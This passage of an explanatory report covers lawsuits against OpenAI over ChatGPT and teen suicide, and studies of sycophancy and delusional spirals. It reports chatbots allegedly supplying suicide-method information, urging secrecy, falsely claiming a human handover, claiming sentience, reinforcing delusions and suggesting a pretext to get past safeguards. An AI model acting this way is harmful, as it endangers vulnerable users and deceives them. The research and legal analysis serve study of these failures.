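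Sycophancy also explains only some of the alleged conduct. Approving of a teenager's decision to hide his pain would be social sycophancy. Giving him information about suicide methods is a different failure, since a chatbot can do that without flattering him or agreeing with him. In one exchange, Adam reportedly wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep his thoughts between them. If so, it opposed what he said he wanted. The family's broader theory, that OpenAI designed the chatbot to hold his attention, explains this exchange better than sycophancy does.

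The lawyers base their main example of a safer design on ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. They argue that OpenAI could also have made it refuse requests about suicide methods and end the conversation. The comparison is persuasive for requests about methods but weaker for conversations about suicidal feelings, because someone who has just disclosed them may experience an abrupt refusal as rejection. The family's later filing cites a less drastic option from a group of clinicians, who wrote to OpenAI in September 2025. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

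The complaint uses scores from OpenAI's moderation system, which estimates how likely a message is to contain harmful material, to argue that the company could have detected the danger. The system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, fewer than half of them (181) with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The last image Adam sent scored 0%, so an automatic cut-off would have missed it, although many earlier messages could have triggered one.

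The complaint describes this as real-time tracking but does not explain how the lawyers obtained the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's saved messages through it afterwards. That would be good evidence of what OpenAI could have detected, but not of what its systems recorded at the time.

The lawyers also cite the system card for GPT-5, a safety document that OpenAI published on 7 August 2025. By their account, GPT-4o passed 100% of single-prompt tests involving requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of tests that used conversations of several turns. They infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before releasing it. But scores published in August 2025 cannot prove what OpenAI had measured before the launch in May 2024. The two scores also come from different tests, so conversation length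 alone may not explain the gap.

The family must also prove that the design was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. They argue that the features drew him into dependence and that the chatbot then encouraged him and gave him information he used. The last step is the easiest to check against a chat log. It is much harder to show that he would have relied on ChatGPT less if it had flattered him less.

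### The amended complaint

That autumn the family filed *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, which has the same seven claims but more directly accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing a safeguard. It says OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, the first Model Spec instead instructed it to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. The lawyers say Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

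The documents reprinted in the complaint support a narrower version of this story. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", not all discussion of suicide. Under the later Spec, ChatGPT was still supposed to offer crisis resources and avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm. But an instruction never to leave the conversation could easily conflict with those rules, and it gives the family a specific design decision to challenge. The rise in Adam's use is weaker evidence, because a worsening crisis could also have caused it.

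The amended complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, and treats it as proof that the company hid a known flaw. Later it calls the same explanation a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule. Both claims could be true, but the second emphasizes long conversations less and OpenAI's instructions to the model more.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and argued that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company wrote that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people in his life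 and they ignored him.

OpenAI's second defence was that Adam had misused ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company cited its terms of use, which bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, prohibit its use for self-harm and forbid users to bypass its safeguards. Under the terms, users also accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk. OpenAI said the harm occurred partly because Adam failed to heed warnings and partly because other people failed to respond to his distress. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used the chatbot exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to act.

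The family's own complaint quotes Adam saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history is important, but it does not defeat the claim, because a product can be a substantial factor in the death of someone who was already vulnerable. The 100 referrals show that the safeguards often worked as OpenAI intended. Whether they were enough depends on what ChatGPT wrote next, and the Raines allege that it often continued discussing the subject it had just warned about.

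The misuse argument seems weaker. Adam's parents accept that he got past warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, but they allege that ChatGPT itself suggested one. A company can also foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms of use. OpenAI also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, which contradicts the family's claim that the company squeezed months of safety work into a week. The internal test records should show which account is closer to the truth.

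### Product, service or speech

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) gives this argument some support, explaining that courts have typically treated software as a service. The Raines' lawyers seem to have anticipated the argument, since they call ChatGPT a "product and/or product-like software". Their best argument is that OpenAI designed one system and supplied it to millions of people, much as a manufacturer would. If OpenAI wins on this point, the strict-liability claims would probably fail, but the family could still try to prove negligence.

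The nearest precedent is Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the app as a product, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She was not prepared to rule at that stage that the output was speech.

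Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, and she left the speech question open for later. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, therefore went too far in summarising the ruling to mean that chatbot output is not protected speech. Other courts do not have to follow Conway on either point. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so the case will not produce a final judgment on these questions.

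The free-speech defence is still available. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a civil liberties group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train a model and that users add their own expression through prompts. On this view, a jury that punishes a chatbot's words is punishing speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that speech is not always protected, noting that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

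OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. The law is an awkward fit for chatbots because the company's own system writes the replies. Altman seemed to agree in 2023, when he told a Senate hearing that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework", according to Semafor. The two defences are also in tension, because the more a chatbot's output is its developer's own expression, the harder it is to call it someone else's content.

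### From one lawsuit to 33

Seven more plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reported that they alleged suicides and psychological injuries and accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's release. Four suits concerned deaths. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin sued over harm to themselves, which brought the delusion cases into court alongside the suicides.

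One suit concerned Zane Shamblin. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no handover took place. If the allegation is true, the message was a false statement about the product itself, which would be easier to prove than a general tendency to validate users.

The Soelberg cases test the theory differently because the first suit was brought on behalf of someone other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had validated Soelberg's paranoid beliefs about her. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI can hardly argue that Adams misused ChatGPT or accepted its terms. But her estate has to link the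 chatbot's replies to another person's decision to kill, which makes causation harder to prove.

The lawyers behind the November suits asked the state courts to manage their cases and Raine together. In their petition, they repeated the Raine complaint's list of harmful features almost word for word, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". They also asserted that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, a claim the published case reports do not establish. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it.

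On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order joined the cases in proceeding JCCP 5431 and paused them until a judge was assigned to oversee them. The proceeding is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but Murphy did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product.

By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. OpenAI had already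 retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so this case cannot rest only on that model's faults. Because introducing new ideas is different from echoing a user's own, the claim again depends more on the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to deepen engagement than on sycophancy.

### The filings as evidence

A complaint is one side's account, and its lawyers choose which messages to quote. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the Raine complaint used "selective portions" of Adam's chats. It gave the court the transcripts, sealed from the public. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is also selective, because it leaves out what came before and after each one.

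Exact numbers can make these accounts look more conclusive than they are. The Raines' lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made. That total could include warnings and the names of crisis lines, so it does not measure encouragement. The complaint also contains at least one slip, dating the same exchange to five days before Adam's death in one place and to the day before in another.

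Claims about OpenAI's internal decisions need more caution than quotations from a chat log. The account of GPT-4o's rushed testing relies partly on press reports. The amended complaint also alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024. This legal phrase means that the lawyers believe the claim but do not know it first-hand.

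Lawsuits can eventually produce better evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. That could reveal which sycophancy tests OpenAI ran, what its staff warned about and how it weighed daily use against safety. Outside researchers have no comparable right to such records. But companies often ask courts to keep these records confidential, and a settlement can end a case before a jury sees them.

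### State attorneys general and legislation

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They wanted outside auditors to test models for such outputs and warned that the companies might already be breaking state law. They treated sycophancy as a consumer safety problem that companies should test for and report, though their letter proved nothing about any individual case.

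The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and sought to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits, which describe sycophancy as a way to build dependency. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states had the same lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages. The suits add a lot of legal pressure, but they should not count as eight independent investigations.

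Consumer-protection suits may avoid some of the obstacles the families face. A state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death, and consumer-protection laws can cover services as well as products.

California has also passed a companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. None of these duties limits how much a chatbot may flatter or agree with its user, but a person injured by a violation can sue under the law without first persuading a court that a chatbot is a product.

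## Studies testing whether sycophancy feeds delusions

Lawsuits claimed that chatbots can cause psychosis before researchers had tested the claim. Since then, researchers have mainly studied the delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up confidence in a false belief. Some have read the chat logs of people who went through one. Others have tested chatbots with simulated users, modelled the process mathematically or run experiments on volunteers.

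### Chat logs from 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, others sent their logs through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

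The team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. When team members checked 560 of these decisions, the model's output matched their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Agreement varied a lot between codes, and was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

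The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, telling one user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings. Sycophancy overall appeared in over 70% of chatbot messages by one of the paper's figures and over 80% by another, but the category is too broad to be very informative because it includes summarising what the user has just said, which is a normal part of good listening.

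Team members checked by hand every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the violent messages. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

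These percentages describe what happens inside a spiral. They cannot be used to estimate how often chatbot use leads to one, because the study in effect included only people who had spiralled. They also do not establish which behaviours are dangerous, because Moore and colleagues had no logs from heavy users who came to no harm for comparison. If chatbots also ascribed grand significance to those users in 37% of messages, that behaviour could not by itself explain why some people spiralled.

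Researchers found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Affection may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot also talk to it longer and draw more affection from it.

### Simulated users and replayed conversations

Scripted conversations let researchers compare how several chatbots respond to the same user. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used 16 scripts of 12 turns each, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half the scripts and hides them behind requests that sound harmless in the other half.

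GPT-4o mini graded the replies of eight models, giving 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for neither challenging nor confirming it and 2 for endorsing it. The average was 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.88, which implies that most replies took a side, with roughly 35% endorsing the delusion and 44% challenging it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored best, at 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42. GPT-4o scored 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst, at 1.34.

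Taken together, the models did worse when the user was indirect. They suggested professional or social support in only 37% of the turns where it was called for, and did so more reliably when the danger was self-harm than when it was financial ruin or isolation. The method's main weakness is that the simulated user's lines were fixed, so the user became more deluded however sensibly the chatbot replied. The scores therefore measure what chatbots say to a deluded person, not whether a better reply would have helped.

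In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another language model, Kimi K2, play the user, so that the simulated user could respond to the chatbot's replies. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, starting from prompts about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. For half of the conversations, research assistants pasted the messages by hand into the version of ChatGPT that ordinary users see. The rest went through the programming interface, which lets software send messages to a model. Most researchers use this interface because it is quicker.

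In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, based on a severity-weighted count of sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply and flattered more often than it pushed back.

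GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as it did in ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help one-fortieth as often, even though both were supposed to be the same model. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. This is a problem for *The Psychogenic Machine* and most other chatbot tests, because they tested models through the programming interface, which few members of the public use.

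Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with SpiralBench, a set of tests that team member Sam Paech had run in August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the programming interface. By October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's own scores also improved between its August and October versions, so the comparison gives some outside support to the company's claim of improvement. It also shows that a test result can be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

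The audit had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and its human graders agreed only moderately. The simulated user was sometimes unrealistic. In one conversation, it agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing from the ambulance and the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with the scenario.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of invented users in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people in the earlier chat-log study. At each user message, they gave a newer model the real conversation up to that point and had GPT-5.1 judge its reply. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of behaviour.

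| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content, including claims to be sentient | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Expressions of attachment or romance | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers picked excerpts that contained the behaviour. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did much better when it answered again. Comparing the two replays is fairer, and delusional content still fell by more than two-thirds between them.

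Progress was uneven. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced it in 64.1% of replies, and Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning did so in about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the replies where the researchers looked for it, far above the original 25%, but it still failed to do so in more than a third of them. Extra reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.4, which is a bad sign for OpenAI's plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, often justified harmful replies in its reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay.

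Chatbots responded worse in longer conversations. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. This independently supports OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. But a replay is artificial, because the user's next message was a response to the original chatbot. *DelusionEval* cannot detect whether a newer model would have talked the user out of the belief at, for example, the third message.

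### A mathematical model of a spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a person has to reason badly to end up in a spiral. In their model, a user is unsure whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion for or against it, and the more confident she is in an opinion, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. She then revises her belief by Bayes' rule:

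odds after the message = odds before × (probability of the message if the claim is true ÷ probability of the message if it is false)

In an invented example, a man gives odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%, that he has discovered a new kind of mathematics. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to encourage him if the discovery is real, so each encouraging message doubles the odds. After just seven messages they stand at 128 to 10, or about 93%. His arithmetic is correct, but his assumption is wrong if the chatbot would have encouraged him either way. In that case the messages are not evidence, and the odds should still be 1 to 10.

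Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of chatbot sycophancy. The claim under discussion was always false, and they counted how often a user who began at even odds became 99% sure of it. Each message multiplied or divided the user's odds by 1.5, so 12 encouraging messages in a row were enough to make her that sure. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every reply, depending on which opinion the user voiced first. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than when none were. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, whatever the user thought, had this effect less often than a sycophantic one at every level, so in the model the agreement itself does harm.

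In the simulations, stopping the chatbot from making things up reduced the number of delusional spirals but did not end them. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of favouring the false claim, so an impartial chatbot supports the claim in 40% of its messages. If the user says she believes the claim, a chatbot that looks at two pieces of evidence and picks the more agreeable one will support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 16% if she says she disbelieves it. Every message is true, but a user who voices belief in the claim and takes the messages for a random sample sees mostly evidence for something false. If the chatbot always selects evidence this way, then once she is about 71% confident in the false claim, the average message makes her more confident. A real chatbot could do the same to an amateur mathematician by listing outsiders who made great discoveries and leaving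 out how rare they are.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She was not told how often, and estimated this as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she tended to notice and stop trusting the chatbot. Occasional sycophancy is harder to deal with because the chatbot's messages still carry some information, and she cannot tell which ones to discount. She also found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up.

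The risk that remains after a warning has to be small. A Bayesian who starts at even odds and understands how the chatbot works, except for how often it flatters, can become 99% sure of something false at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The paper's large effects therefore come from a user who wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial, whom most readers would not quite call an "ideal" reasoner. Chandra and colleagues rightly reply that even a slight increase in risk matters when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

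The result also depends on the user having no other source of evidence. Brooks escaped his spiral by asking a second chatbot, but users in the model can't consult another chatbot, a relative or a doctor. The model also excludes people who, unlike a Bayesian, ignore what a chatbot tells them. It shows that sycophancy could produce a spiral in someone who reasons well, but not whether it did so for Torres or Brooks.

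### Experiments on ordinary users

The best evidence that sycophancy changes what people think comes from experiments about everyday quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

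The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends.

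A warmer tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective, much as the Bayesian model would predict.

Participants also preferred the chatbot that flattered them, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported a 9% difference in rated quality. OpenAI had seen the same preference in its A/B test of the April 2025 update.

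Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the two chatbots at random, so what the chatbots said caused the difference between the groups. It is less clear how much of that difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. They measured people's intentions after one short conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

These findings apply to ordinary users because the participants were not patients, and the effects held across differences in personality and attitudes to AI. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about psychosis. Feeling one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that you were right in a quarrel is very different from holding a belief that no evidence can shift. Settling the question would require an experiment that tried to give people delusions, which would be unethical.

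### Other explanations for the spirals

The most serious alternative explanation is that the illness came first. Au Yeung and colleagues, in their article on whether AI psychosis should be a diagnosis, raise the possibility that the chatbot supplies the content of a delusion without causing it. Nielsen and Osler suggest that many of the reported cases resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly, often without an obvious trigger, and clear up within days or weeks. If so, some of these people might have become ill and recovered even if they had never used ChatGPT.

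Prior illness and sycophancy can work together, however. Moore and colleagues, in the chat-log study, cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients, already in psychiatric care, whose chatbot use may have harmed them. The replays in *DelusionEval* are also evidence against the idea that the chatbot plays only a passive role, since different models responded very differently to the same words from the same person. Nobody knows how much those differences would have changed the course of an illness.

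Isolation may matter as much as anything the chatbot writes. Nielsen and Osler argue that a chatbot is one voice among many for most users, but that it can have far more influence on someone who has few other people to talk to. This fits the Bayesian model, in which the user hears only from the chatbot. But people in a delusional spiral also withdraw from their friends and families, so isolation can be a result as well as a cause.

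There is better evidence for the role of long sessions, because adding earlier messages made chatbots behave worse even when the user's latest message was the same. Long sessions could also harm people directly through lost sleep. The effect of a chatbot's memory is still largely untested. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that memory makes delusions worse, but they used temporary chats, and *DelusionEval* also left memory out. Both may therefore underestimate the effect on someone who returns to the same chatbot every night.

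Another possible cause of delusions is the belief that the chatbot is conscious. All 19 participants in the chat-log study treated it as sentient at some point, and nearly all their chatbots claimed to be. But the belief is too common to be a sign of psychosis by itself. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. The belief is also hard to separate from sycophancy. When users treated a chatbot as a person, it became more likely to claim sentience in its next few messages, possibly because that was what they wanted to hear.

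Nielsen and Osler object that nearly all this research is about beliefs. They argue that other people keep us in touch with a shared world partly by seeing things differently from us, while a chatbot that always goes along with its user feels like company but doesn't offer a different view. They call the result "existential drift", a gradual change in what seems real and ordinary, which the user may not notice because the chatbot appears to share their world. Drift need not involve a delusion, and they think it would lead to psychosis only in combination with other vulnerabilities.

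If Nielsen and Osler are right, a chatbot could score well on *The Psychogenic Machine* by never endorsing a delusion and still become the only companion with whom a user's view of the world makes sense. They admit that their account of how this happens is speculative, and they propose no way to measure it. The chat-log study's codes for attachment and claimed sentience come closer to measuring it than a score for confirmed delusions does, but they count what people and chatbots write, while drift is a change in how the world feels to the user.
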